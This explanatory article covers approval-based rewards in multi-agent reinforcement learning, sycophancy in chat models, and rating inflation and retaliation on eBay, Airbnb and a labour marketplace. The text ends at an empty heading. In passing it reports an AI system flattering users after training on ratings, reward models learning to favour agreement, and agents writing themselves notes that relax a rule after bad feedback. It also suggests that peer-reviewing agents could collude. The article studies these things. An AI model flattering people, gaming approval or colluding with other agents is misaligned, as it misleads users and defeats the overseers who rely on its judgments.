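# Agents trained on peer approval and the drift toward approval seeking

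## What it means to reward an agent with approval

An approval reward is a reward that depends on whether others praise or blame what an agent did. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) used public disapproval as the signal to get groups of simulated agents to clean up the same kind of pollution, and the groups' earnings rose. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), by contrast, reports that an update to GPT-4o, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, flattered people so much that the company began withdrawing it within days.

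Approvers are the people or agents whose praise and blame supply the reward. They may be other agents in a simulation, users rating a chatbot, or language models reviewing one another's work. Their approval usually stands in for something else, such as a clean river or a correct answer. Approval seeking is behaviour aimed at winning approval even when this departs from the goal it was meant to track.

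### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. At first the thermostat switches at random, but after many attempts it arrives at a sensible policy, such as turning the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F.

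Training is designed to increase a sum of rewards over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Anything missing from that sum has no influence on training. The reward in the thermostat example leaves out fuel use, so training does nothing to discourage waste. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it.

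Some of an agent's reward comes from the environment, such as a point for eating an apple. A designer can also add an intrinsic reward, which is a term built into the agent itself. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built agents that lose a little reward whenever they have recently earned more than the others, a crude version of guilt. This term doesn't require anyone's approval, because the designer wrote the preference into the agent. Approval can be either kind of reward. A game's rules may let one player penalize another, so that a player who is blamed loses points, or a designer may have the agent count a thumbs-up as reward even though the environment gives nothing for it.

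### Cleanup, a social dilemma

The problem is harder when several agents learn at once. Each has its own policy and reward, and the actions that bring one agent the most reward depend on what the others do, which keeps changing as they learn. Many such settings are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by not contributing but all do better if all contribute.

Cleanup is a simple video game of this kind. In the version that Hughes and colleagues describe, five agents move around a grid and get one point for each apple they eat. Waste builds up over time in a river separate from the orchard. More waste makes the apples grow more slowly, and past a threshold they stop growing. Each episode starts just past that threshold, so no agent can eat until one has cleaned the river. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) explains that cleaning works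 only at short range, so an agent has to leave the orchard and go without apples while it cleans. Agents can also fire a beam that punishes another player. In the 2020 version, the target of a hit loses 50 points and the shooter loses 1. Researchers still use the game often, and *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) notes that it is now part of Melting Pot 2.0, a collection of multi-agent tests.

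The dilemma is easier to see in a simplified version with four agents. Suppose that in each round an agent in the orchard picks 3 apples, an agent cleaning the river picks 1, and each cleaner makes enough extra fruit grow for all four agents to pick one more. Each agent then gets 5 apples if all four clean and 3 if nobody does. But a lone cleaner gets only 2, and an agent that stays in the orchard while the other three clean gets 6. Whatever the others do, an agent gets one more apple by staying in the orchard than by cleaning.

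Hughes and colleagues give a formal test for such games. Players must earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects (here 5 against 3) or when they cooperate alone (5 against 2). There must also be at least one reason to defect, either fear or greed. Fear applies if a cooperator does worse than a defector when few others cooperate (2 against 3). Greed applies if free-riding earns more than cooperating when most others cooperate (6 against 5). To check the full game, Cleanup, they trained some agents that could not clean, gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cleaning, and compared what each kind earned. Cleanup met the conditions, and ordinary reinforcement learners rewarded only for their own apples failed to reach the cooperative outcome.

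### Adding approval to the reward

Agents have trouble learning to clean partly because a cleaner loses apples at once, while the gain comes later and goes mostly to others, which makes the two hard to connect. Approval can come immediately. Cadenas makes a similar point about people in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*. A farmer whose crop fails next year can't easily tell whether to blame the technique, the seed or the weather, but someone who knows the work can show displeasure while the farmer is still planting.

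The general form of an approval reward is:

total reward = environmental reward + w × (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

Here a₁ is the approval from the first approver, a₂ from the second, and so on, with +1 for praise, −1 for blame and 0 for neither. The weight w sets how many apples one approval is worth. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses this sum without a weight, so an agent receives the environment's reward plus whatever the other agents give it. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) multiplies instead of adding, so a good reputation scales up an agent's reward from the game but has no effect if that reward is zero.

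Suppose one agent in the four-agent game has the other three as its approvers, with w = 0.5. Nobody else is cleaning, so the agent gets 2 apples if it cleans and 3 if it stays in the orchard. The approvers also mistakenly believe that the river is clean enough, and the agent can agree with them or contradict them without losing apples. At first, each approver gives +1 for cleaning, regardless of what the agent says. Later, each gives +1 for agreement, whether or not the agent cleans.

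| What the agent does | Apples | Total reward when approval tracks cleaning | Total reward when approval tracks agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans and contradicts | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Cleans and agrees | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Stays and contradicts | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Stays and agrees | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |

Under the new standard, the best policy changes from cleaning to staying in the orchard and agreeing, although the agent, the formula and the weight stay the same. An agent that cleans gives up an apple, so three approvals make up for the loss only if w is above 1/3. Agreeing doesn't require giving up any apples, so any positive weight is enough to encourage it. Counting approvals would not reveal the change, because an agent that agrees while cleaning gets three under the old standard, and an agent that agrees from the orchard gets three under the new one.

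Cleaning can lose its advantage even if only some of the approvers switch to rewarding agreement. If one switches, the agent gets the same reward for cleaning as for staying, provided it agrees. If two switch, it gets 4 for staying and 3.5 for cleaning. A larger weight can make cleaning the better choice again if at least one approver still rewards it. At w = 2, one such approver is enough to make cleaning worth the lost apple. If none remain, a larger weight only increases the reward for agreement.

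### How approval reaches the agent

A thumbs-down can affect a chatbot in three ways. It can go into the data used to retrain the model, stay in the conversation for the model to read, or lower a public score that other users consult.

OpenAI says it trains its chat models by having them write responses to a prompt, rating those responses with a set of reward signals, and updating the model to make the higher-rated ones more likely. Because this retraining changes the model's weights, its effect lasts beyond the conversation and reaches later users who never rated anything.

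The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that a second model predicts people will prefer. Lambert divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train the second model, called the reward model, to give higher scores to answers people prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score well, commonly with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. The score is only an estimate of human approval and may be wrong in ways that no rater intended. The penalty is there because a language model trained to maximize the score without restraint can end up exploiting those errors. RLHF is now one part of a longer process, in which developers also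 train models against checks that need nobody's approval, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right.

Approval can also influence an agent through its memory, without changing its weights. A language model takes in earlier exchanges as part of its input, so a complaint about one answer can shape the next. Researchers disagree about how much the verdict itself matters. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, showed models their previous responses with a numerical score for each, and the responses improved as the record grew. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran similar tests with the scores flipped, randomised or deleted, and the improvement hardly changed, so most of it came from seeing the earlier attempts. When they held those attempts fixed, true scores beat all three alternatives (false scores, random scores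 and the no-memory baseline) in only 14 of 360 model-task pairings.

That result counts against the simple idea that a model adjusts its behavior to the scores it sees. But Kwon and colleagues studied raw scores on coding and science tasks, and did not study agents that turn feedback into written lessons. Such agents may be more susceptible to feedback. In *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote themselves notes relaxing a rule after unfavorable feedback, and then often acted on those notes.

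Stored information about a user can also increase sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of context from 38 users and found that a memory profile of the user raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement measure by 45%. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) likewise finds that memory systems may increase sycophancy from one session to the next. Remembered approval doesn't explain all of this, though, since Jain and Park found that some models became more agreeable even with synthetic context that came from no user.

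The public score is a form of reputation, a shared record or opinion of an agent's past conduct that other people or agents use to decide how to treat it. Ren and colleagues compute reputation as a running average of the assessments an agent's neighbours make each round, and the neighbours take it into account when they decide whether to cooperate. A bad assessment may therefore do the agent little harm at first but considerable harm later. In principle, reputation can influence the agent even without an approval term in its reward, because losing cooperation already lowers that reward.

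### Four outcomes

Rewarding agents with approval is meant to produce cooperation, in which agents give something up for a common benefit because the approval makes it worthwhile. A sanction is an act by which one agent rewards or punishes another for its behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reports a long-standing view that norms backed by sanctions can solve this kind of dilemma between individual and common benefit.

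The right-hand column of the table describes flattery, in which the agent wins approval by pleasing its approvers at the expense of what their approval was meant to track. In AI systems, this is called sycophancy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes one way it arises in RLHF. Reward models have trouble distinguishing helpfulness from agreement, so they learn to give higher scores to answers that mirror the user's views. Reinforcement learning then amplifies this bias.

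Agents collude when they raise each other's rewards at the expense of the task or rule they were meant to serve. Unlike an approver fooled by flattery, a colluding approver gets something in return. *Sharing a Reward Based on Peer Evaluations* (Carvalho and Larson, 2013) studies how a group might divide a fixed sum according to members' ratings of one another. Under its direct-rating scheme, no member can gain by misreporting on their own, but the scheme can still be prone to collusion if members coordinate their ratings.

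In norm capture, a group enforces a norm that serves few or none of its members. Many human norms persist although they are inefficient and even widely unpopular, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In simulations by Vinitsky and colleagues, some groups settled on planting blue berries, although half the agents preferred red and half preferred green. This is a mild case, since a field of one colour still grows faster than a mixed one.

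These outcomes overlap. Two agents that flatter each other are close to colluding, and a group that punishes anyone who refuses to join in has acquired a bad norm.

### Three questions about the approvers

Which way an approval reward is likely to go depends partly on what the approvers can observe. Agents in Cleanup see only a limited area around themselves, so one in the orchard may not know who is at the river. Vinitsky and colleagues addressed this in their games by giving each agent a colour that showed its most recent work, which made free-riders easy to spot. Agents who see an act may still not see its effects. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), agents see what their peers do but not what they earn, so they estimate those earnings from their own rewards. This works as well as knowing the true earnings in some settings, but less well in others.

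What approvers gain by approving also matters. Cadenas argues that approval is reliable only when the approver's and learner's interests at least partly align. A farmer, for example, has no incentive to teach his own child a bad technique, but a stranger might. Approvers in the small Cleanup game eat the fruit that a cleaner makes possible, so they have a reason to praise cleaning. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a business plan may enjoy hearing that it is excellent and discover the harm from that answer long after rating it.

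Finally, an agent may be able to change what its approvers approve of. An apple is worth one point however the agent behaves, but approvers may be learning as well. In the design by Ren and colleagues, each agent learns how to rate its neighbours from its own payoffs, so raters could come to approve of whatever conduct pays them. People's opinions can also shift, sometimes in conversation with the system they are rating. An agent with approvers like these can earn more reward by doing what they already like or by getting them to like what it does.

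## Work groups and marketplaces where people trade approval

The American sociologist George Homans argued that groups get effort from their members through an exchange. Members who meet their obligations to the group receive approval and standing, while those who don't can expect some ostracism. Homans called a group cohesive when "many members reward one another" and expected such groups to enforce their norms better, since their members have more approval to lose.

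The approval need not go to useful work. Flache (2004) notes in *How May Virtual Communication Shape Cooperation in a Work Team?* that classic factory studies often focused on workers who colluded to hold down output, against the firm's interest. But approval can fail to encourage effort even when the whole team gains from each member's work, for example through a group bonus. Andreas Flache and Michael Macy argued in 1996 that people who want their colleagues' friendship may tolerate idleness for fear of losing that friendship, which can let a shirker with approval to give escape pressure to work.

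### How pairs learn to exchange approval

Flache and Macy tested this argument in a computer simulation. Flache's 2004 model uses the same kind of learning, and its equations show how the failure can happen. In each round, ten team members each decide whether to work or shirk, and whether to approve of each of the other nine. In one version, a member who works adds 0.1 to everyone's pay, including their own, at a personal cost of 0.33. If all ten work, each nets 0.67, but a lone shirker earns 0.9. Each approval received is worth 0.2, twice what one colleague's work adds to a member's pay, and giving approval costs nothing.

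The members don't calculate their best strategy. They learn by the Bush-Mosteller rule, a model of learning from 1950s psychology. At first they make every choice with probability 0.5. After each round they compare the outcome with a standard, set halfway between the best and worst payoffs they could have received. If p is the probability of the choice they just made, the rule changes it as follows:

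after a satisfying outcome: new p = p + R(1 − p)

after a disappointing outcome: new p = p − Rp

R is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the strength of the satisfaction or disappointment. If R is 0.5, one satisfying outcome raises p from 0.5 to 0.75, and a second raises it to 0.875. A disappointing first outcome would lower p from 0.5 to 0.25.

Members judge their choice to work or shirk by their pay and all the approval they received, minus the cost of any effort. They separately judge their choice to approve of a colleague, based only on what that colleague did. The table applies Flache's equation to members who care only whether the colleague worked, and to members who also value the colleague's approval at 0.2. Positive numbers mean satisfaction and negative numbers mean disappointment.

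| What the colleague does | Only work counts | Work and approval count |
|---|---|---|
| Works and approves | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| Works and doesn't approve | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Shirks and approves | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Shirks and doesn't approve | −0.05 | −0.15 |

When only work counts, approving of a shirker is always disappointing, so members do it less. Once a colleague's approval counts for more than that colleague's work, approving of a shirker is satisfying if the shirker returns the approval, and approving of a hard worker is disappointing if the hard worker doesn't.

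When everyone shirks and approves of everyone else, each member receives nine approvals, worth 1.8 in total, which exceeds the standard of 1.235 for judging the decision to shirk. If members value approval for its own sake, they are satisfied with both shirking and approving and keep doing both, though each would be 0.67 better off if everyone worked. If only work counts, they regret approving of shirkers and begin to withhold approval. A shirker who then receives fewer than seven approvals is also dissatisfied and becomes more likely to try working.

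A team in which everyone works and approves would also satisfy all its members, but exchanges between two people are easier to discover. If each person cooperates with probability 0.5, two people will both cooperate one time in four, while all ten members of a group will do so only about one time in a thousand. Ten people form 45 pairs, so about 11 would succeed by chance in the first round. The difference is smaller for groups that don't need everyone to cooperate. In one of Flache's setups without approval, seven workers are enough to satisfy the whole team, and at least seven would work by chance in about one round in six. That is still less often than a given pair would succeed, and a pair doesn't have to wait for the rest of the team.

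In Flache and Macy's simulation, members learned to trade approval in pairs more readily than they learned to meet their obligations to the group, and they kept up their friendships while the obligations lapsed. This resembles collusion, although nobody plans it. Language-model agents that accept each other's work could develop a similar exchange.

Approval can still support the common good in this model if people give it for work. In Flache's simulations of ten-person teams without approval, members worked about 34% of the time after 1,000 rounds. When each approval was worth 0.2 and members gave it only in response to work, they worked about 80% of the time. In longer runs the rate reached 100%, typically after about 5,000 rounds.

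Stronger ties can therefore help or hurt. When Flache moved the second kind of team entirely online and made approval worth a quarter less, cooperation fell from about 80% to about 60%, because shirkers had less to lose. But in teams where people mainly want to be liked, Flache expected weaker ties to help, because members would find it easier to stop approving of a shirker.

### When colleagues can't see effort

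People may have more foresight than these learners, but foresight doesn't always prevent this failure. Flache later used game theory to show that rational members can fail this way too when their work is uncertain, meaning that an honest effort may come to nothing.

Rational workers can sustain cooperation in a group if each works only as long as enough of the others do. The threat to stop working deters shirking only if members sometimes carry it out. Suppose all ten members of a group work, but each has a 10% chance of failing through bad luck. At least one will fail in about 65% of rounds. If colleagues can't tell bad luck from idleness, they either punish people who worked or let shirkers escape, and both reduce what the group gains from cooperating. Two friends can judge each other more easily because each can see whether the other is being friendly. The more members depend on their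 peers' approval, the more of the common benefit they may rationally give up to protect those relationships. Approval is therefore more likely to support the common good when effort is easy to judge and members don't depend heavily on each other's friendship.

In Flache's 2004 simulation, the visibility of effort affected cooperation even without any approval. Simulated office workers could see whether a colleague had tried, while online workers could see only the result. With a 10% chance of failure, cooperation was about 70% in an office team and about 40% in a fully online one. With a 1% chance, the two teams hardly differed.

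### When colleagues compete for a reward

Colleagues may also see effort clearly and dislike it. Kitts (2006), in *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms*, simulated groups whose members received a separate incentive for contributing to a common good. He varied the size of the incentive, how much members had to compete for it and how strongly they influenced one another. Norms supported contributing under a broad range of conditions, but under others the incentives led to norms against it.

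An example separate from Kitts's model shows why competition matters. Suppose each person who works adds 0.1 to everyone's pay, and those who work also split a prize of 4 equally. With five people working, each receives 0.8 from the prize, but if a sixth joins, each share falls to about 0.67. The original five gain 0.1 from the newcomer's work but lose about 0.13 in prize money, so they have a reason to discourage the newcomer from working. With a prize of 2, they would lose only about 0.07 and would welcome the help. The conflict would also disappear if everyone could earn the same bonus without reducing anyone else's.

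Larger incentives and closer ties can then make matters worse, because members have more reason to discourage work and more power to do so. Kitts's mathematical follow-up, *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms* (2008), finds that second-order free riding, in which people leave praising and blaming to others, may also help the group if the norm they neglect to enforce is one against contributing. Researchers usually count such free riding as a problem. The members in this illustration have their own reason to oppose hard work, unlike people who enforce an unpopular norm because they misjudge what others want.

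### Retaliation on eBay

These results come from models, but online marketplaces have records of real people exchanging approval, although strangers also use the ratings to decide whom to trust. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) studied 700,000 eBay transactions from seven countries in 2006 and 2007. After each sale, the buyer and seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and eBay published each rating immediately.

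Buyers had more reason to complain because they paid before the seller shipped anything. But sellers could answer a complaint with a negative rating of their own. Many buyers had reason to care about this because eBay combined people's ratings as buyers and as sellers into one score, and about 65% of traders in one of the datasets had both bought and sold.

About 70% of buyers and sellers left ratings. If they had decided independently, both would have left one in 49% of transactions, but both did in about 64%. Sellers were much more likely than buyers to match a rating they had already seen. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller went second and 0.35 when the buyer did. When both ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn, the seller had gone second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day if the buyer's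 was also negative, but took about three days if it was positive.

Both sides may dislike a sale that went wrong, which would explain some of the matching negative ratings but not why they depended so heavily on who rated first. Retaliation accounted for less than 1.2% of the cases in which both sides left ratings. Fear of retaliation could still distort many more cases, because buyers could stay silent or wait for the seller to rate them first. Bolton and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of eBay transactions. Yet two-thirds of users with any ratings had a perfect record.

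Reciprocity also helped put more successful sales on record, because sellers often gave a good rating first, or promised one, to encourage buyers to respond. Bolton and colleagues therefore considered two reforms that would reduce retaliation without abolishing mutual ratings. One would hide both ratings until each side had submitted one or the deadline had passed. The other would keep the existing ratings and let buyers add detailed ones that sellers couldn't answer.

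Evidence from other websites is mixed. On eBay's Brazilian site, which already hid ratings, 18.7% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or withdrawn, compared with 1.4% in the United States. Different customs or postal services could explain part of that gap. After RentACoder, a marketplace for programmers, switched to hidden ratings in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but programmers received fewer ratings.

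The researchers compared the reforms under the same conditions in a laboratory market with 192 students. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for a product, the winner paid, and the seller then chose what quality to deliver, from 0% to 100%. Everyone played both roles, so a bad rating received as a buyer could hurt that person later as a seller. The computer collected payments automatically, so buyers couldn't cheat and a seller's negative rating could only be retaliation.

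| | Original system | Hidden ratings | Added detailed ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Change in market efficiency | — | +16% (not significant) | +27% |

With either reform, buyers judged middling quality more harshly, and good ratings became a better guide to quality. A seller with a score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality under the original system, and about 80% under each alternative. Only the detailed ratings clearly improved efficiency, the share of possible gains from trade that the market achieved.

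eBay, which the researchers were advising, introduced detailed ratings in spring 2007. Buyers could now rate a seller's description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges from one to five stars. Sellers saw only averages, so they couldn't tell who had given which rating. Few sellers had a perfect average on the new scale, although most still had a perfect record on the old one.

The reform gave dissatisfied buyers a safer way to complain, but it hardly changed the original ratings. About 15% of buyers who gave the lowest detailed rating still rated the seller positively in public. They had good reason to, since sellers retaliated against 47% of these very dissatisfied buyers who left a negative public rating, but only 0.4% of those who left a positive one. Bolton and colleagues also report that sellers with good detailed ratings became more likely to sell their goods and those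 with poor ratings less likely, but eBay asked the researchers to keep the supporting data confidential. Other researchers found that the ratings became more informative and buyers more satisfied after eBay later stopped sellers from answering bad ratings with negative ones.

### Simultaneous reviews on Airbnb

*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2018) analyses a large experiment that Airbnb ran on its users. One group's reviews appeared immediately, while the other group's stayed hidden until both guest and host had written a review.

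Hiding reviews made people less likely to retaliate or return favours, and ratings fell. Unlike the students in the laboratory, Airbnb users also wrote more reviews under this system. Fradkin and colleagues attribute the increase to users' curiosity about the other person's review, their wish to have their own published, or both.

However, the share of five-star ratings fell by only 1.2%, according to *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020). Guests and hosts could no longer respond to each other's ratings, but they may still have had other reasons to be generous.

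Another problem is that dissatisfied guests may not bother to write reviews. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) describes a separate Airbnb experiment that offered guests a coupon to review places that had no reviews yet. The offer brought in more reviews, and these were more negative on average. But the listings sold the same number of nights as before, and measures of the quality of guests' stays did not improve, so more candid reviews don't necessarily lead to better conduct.

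### Why ratings keep rising

Ratings can inflate even when nobody can retaliate with a bad rating. Filippas and colleagues studied a large online labour market where employers hire people for remote jobs such as programming and data entry. The site hid both sides' ratings until each had submitted one or 14 days had passed. The average rating of workers still rose from 3.74 stars in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%.

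Some of this could reflect better work. To find out how much, the researchers compared public ratings with private feedback that the site collected from employers for ten months and didn't show to workers or other employers. About 15% of employers said privately that they probably or definitely wouldn't hire the worker again, but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who said "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave more than four stars. Over the same period, average private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly.

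The researchers also trained a model to predict star ratings from the wording of early reviews, then applied it to later ones. The wording had become more favourable, but not by enough to explain the higher ratings. They estimated that more than half of the rise in ratings over six years came from employers lowering their standards. Employers who described work as "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. If written comments had become more generous too, the method would underestimate the inflation.

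Surveys by the site, reported in a 2019 version of the paper, suggest two motives. Some employers feared retaliation, which could still take the form of complaints or a refusal to cooperate in future. Others didn't want to hurt the worker's prospects. Either motive could make ratings generous, but ratings would keep rising only if a given rating did more harm to workers over time. Filippas and colleagues argue that it does. Four stars is above average when the average is 3.74 and well below it when the average is 4.85. Employers who don't want to harm an adequate worker must therefore give higher ratings than before, which raises the average again without any worker having to persuade them to change their standards.

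After ten months the site began publishing averages of the private ratings, which helped separate the two motives. Each average combined several ratings, so workers usually couldn't identify who had given a bad one, but a bad rating could still hurt them. The ratings began to rise immediately, while the tone of written reviews changed little. If employers had feared only retaliation, publishing the averages should have made little difference to the ratings. The 2019 version projected that, if the rise continued at the same rate, the average would reach the maximum in about seven years.

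Filippas and colleagues also found rising ratings in four other marketplaces, but they separated inflation from real improvement only in the labour market. High ratings can still be useful. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) built a model of how people rate sellers and fitted it to eBay data. After 25 transactions, the ratings identified the seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. Even if nearly every rating is positive, a few bad ones may be enough to reveal a poor seller.

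Sellers can also earn good ratings without improving what they sell. *Harvesting Ratings* models a market in which buyers rate value for money and a newcomer competes with an established firm. A low-quality newcomer may cut its prices at first to collect good ratings that will help it later. Future buyers see the ratings but can't tell whether the seller earned them with good products or low prices.

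## Agents rewarded for influencing or paying one another

A seller who cuts prices to collect good ratings is, in effect, buying approval. Researchers have built simpler versions of this into simulated agents. Some agents earn reward for changing what others do, whether or not anyone approves. Others can add directly to each other's reward, and the most elaborate of these learn how much reward to give and for what.

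### A reward for changing what others do

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an intrinsic reward for influence:

total reward = α × environmental reward + β × influence

The weights α and β set how much each part counts. Suppose one agent, the speaker, has just acted where another, the listener, could respond. The calculation starts with the listener's probability of taking each possible next action, given what the speaker did. It then swaps in other actions the speaker could have taken and works out the listener's probabilities again. Averaging over these alternatives, weighted by how likely the speaker was to choose each one, gives a prediction for the listener that ignores what the speaker did. The speaker's reward is the divergence between the two predictions:

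influence = Σ p(a | signal) × ln[p(a | signal) / p(a)]

The sum runs over the listener's possible actions a. If there are several listeners, the speaker's reward is the total over all of them.

For example, a speaker sends two signals equally often. The listener goes left with probability 0.9 after the first signal and 0.1 after the second, so its average chance of going left is 0.5. For either signal, the speaker earns 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A speaker that always sent the first signal would earn nothing, because the listener's average chance of going left would equal its chance after that signal.

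The formula doesn't account for what lies to the left, so a speaker gets 0.37 whether it sends the listener towards apples or away from them. Influence is therefore not a form of benevolence. It isn't approval either, since the listener never judges the speaker and may be worse off for having responded.

### Three experiments with influence

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in groups of five agents playing Cleanup and a second social dilemma called Harvest. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and a patch stops producing if agents strip it too quickly. Each agent gains by picking now, but the group does better if everyone holds back.

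In the first experiment, only some of the agents earned the influence reward, and the training program read the listeners' probabilities directly from their policies. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary reinforcement learners and a control group that could see each other's actions but earned nothing for influence. The control group did better than the ordinary learners, and the group with the influence reward did best. In one Cleanup run, the influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Another agent, which couldn't see that part of the orchard, could tell from the movement that an apple had grown there.

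The second experiment let every agent send one of a few symbols at each step. One part of the agent chose the symbols and earned reward for influence, while a separate part chose actions and earned reward only for apples. In Cleanup, the agents that did best earned no environmental reward for their symbols. Agents that could send symbols but earned no reward for influence showed almost no sign of coordinating through them.

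In the third experiment, the agents no longer had access to each other's policies. Each agent trained its own network to predict what the others would do next, and used the predictions to estimate its influence on them. Because these estimates were less reliable for agents out of sight, each agent was rewarded only for influencing those it could see.

| Agents | Final group reward in Cleanup | Final group reward in Harvest |
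|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse agents (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence from a learned model | 392 | 588 |

All three versions of the influence agents beat the ordinary learners in both games, but each beat the inequity-averse agents in only one. The influence agents have a practical advantage because they only need to see what others do, while inequity-averse agents need to see what others earn. The scores come from the best settings the researchers found, with five random seeds each. The influence agents still beat the study's own baselines when the researchers averaged over the five best settings.

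### What kept influence useful

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others in ways that don't help them. They argue that the message channel avoids this problem because listeners could ignore messages and were rewarded only for collecting apples. A listener would therefore keep responding to a symbol only if doing so helped it collect apples.

The results fit this explanation. Speakers had above-average influence in fewer than 10% of time steps, which suggests that listeners were selective. Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, agents that others influenced more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Better players might also be better listeners, so the correlation doesn't prove that the messages raised earnings. The agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that sent false signals would have lost its influence.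 Jaques and colleagues note that this may not hold in one-off encounters.

The first experiment had a weaker safeguard because, in the best settings for Cleanup, listeners also earned reward for being influenced. This gave them a reason to follow a signal even if it carried no information about apples.

A small test shows how rewarding influence can produce behaviour that looks kind. One agent could open a box in which another was trapped, or carry on eating apples. An ordinary learner never opened the box, while an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of trials. Freeing the trapped agent changes what that agent does, so opening the box earns a large influence reward. The same formula would reward locking an agent in if that changed its behaviour as much.

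One remedy is to reward only influence that helps. Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, rewarded agents for actions estimated to bring teammates closer to their own targets. In a task where two agents had to reach the same room, this method succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 25% for the original influence reward. But the method also rewarded agents for trying unfamiliar behaviour, so the new influence reward may explain only part of the difference.

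Rewarding agents for the group's earnings doesn't guarantee that every member benefits either. Jaques and colleagues also trained agents directly on everyone's earnings. These agents collected more in total, but in every Cleanup solution that scored above 20 points, at least one agent ended with nothing.

### Gifts between agents

An influencer changes what others do without touching their rewards. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents add to each other's rewards directly. Ten agents played Harvest with two beams. One beam removed the agents it hit from the game for 25 steps, and the other shared a gift worth one apple among all the agents in range. Three rules governed what a gift cost:

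- Under the zero-sum rule, the giver lost as much as it gave.
- Under the fixed-budget rule, each agent had 40 gifts per episode that it couldn't spend on itself.
- Under the replenishable rule, an agent earned one gift for every two apples it collected.

Under both budget rules, agents gave away only what they could not have kept, which makes these gifts more like ordinary praise. The gifts didn't prevent a collapse. Groups with either budget, like groups without gifts, stripped the orchard and earned very little between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500. Groups under the zero-sum rule dipped only briefly and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes earlier than the others.

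Much of this result came from the agents' improved aim with the beam rather than from generosity. Early in training, the agents acted largely at random, so they often gave gifts by accident. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver lost an apple each time this happened with anyone in range. Lupu and Precup suggest that agents learned to shoot others out of range to avoid this loss. They were already skilled with the beam when the group needed it to limit the number of harvesters.

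Some evidence suggests that the gifts also encouraged restraint. When the researchers took agents from different stages of training and disabled both beams, those trained under the zero-sum rule harvested more sustainably for a time. They too eventually became greedy, and gifts fell towards zero under all three rules. An agent did best by keeping its apples and accepting gifts from others, and because the agents all looked alike, none could identify those that never gave back. Lupu and Precup draw on evolutionary biology to argue that lasting generosity requires many chances to reciprocate and a way to identify cheaters.

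Temporary gifts can be enough when agents need help only to start cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, two agents can each forage for a small, certain meal or hunt together for a larger one, but hunting alone brings a severe penalty. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) reports that agents without gifts often settle for foraging. With gifts, they reward each other early in training, which makes hunting less risky, and they learn to hunt together. Once both do so, neither gains by stopping, so they no longer need gifts. In Harvest, by contrast, agents are always tempted to take another apple.

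### Rewards reshaped by peer evaluations

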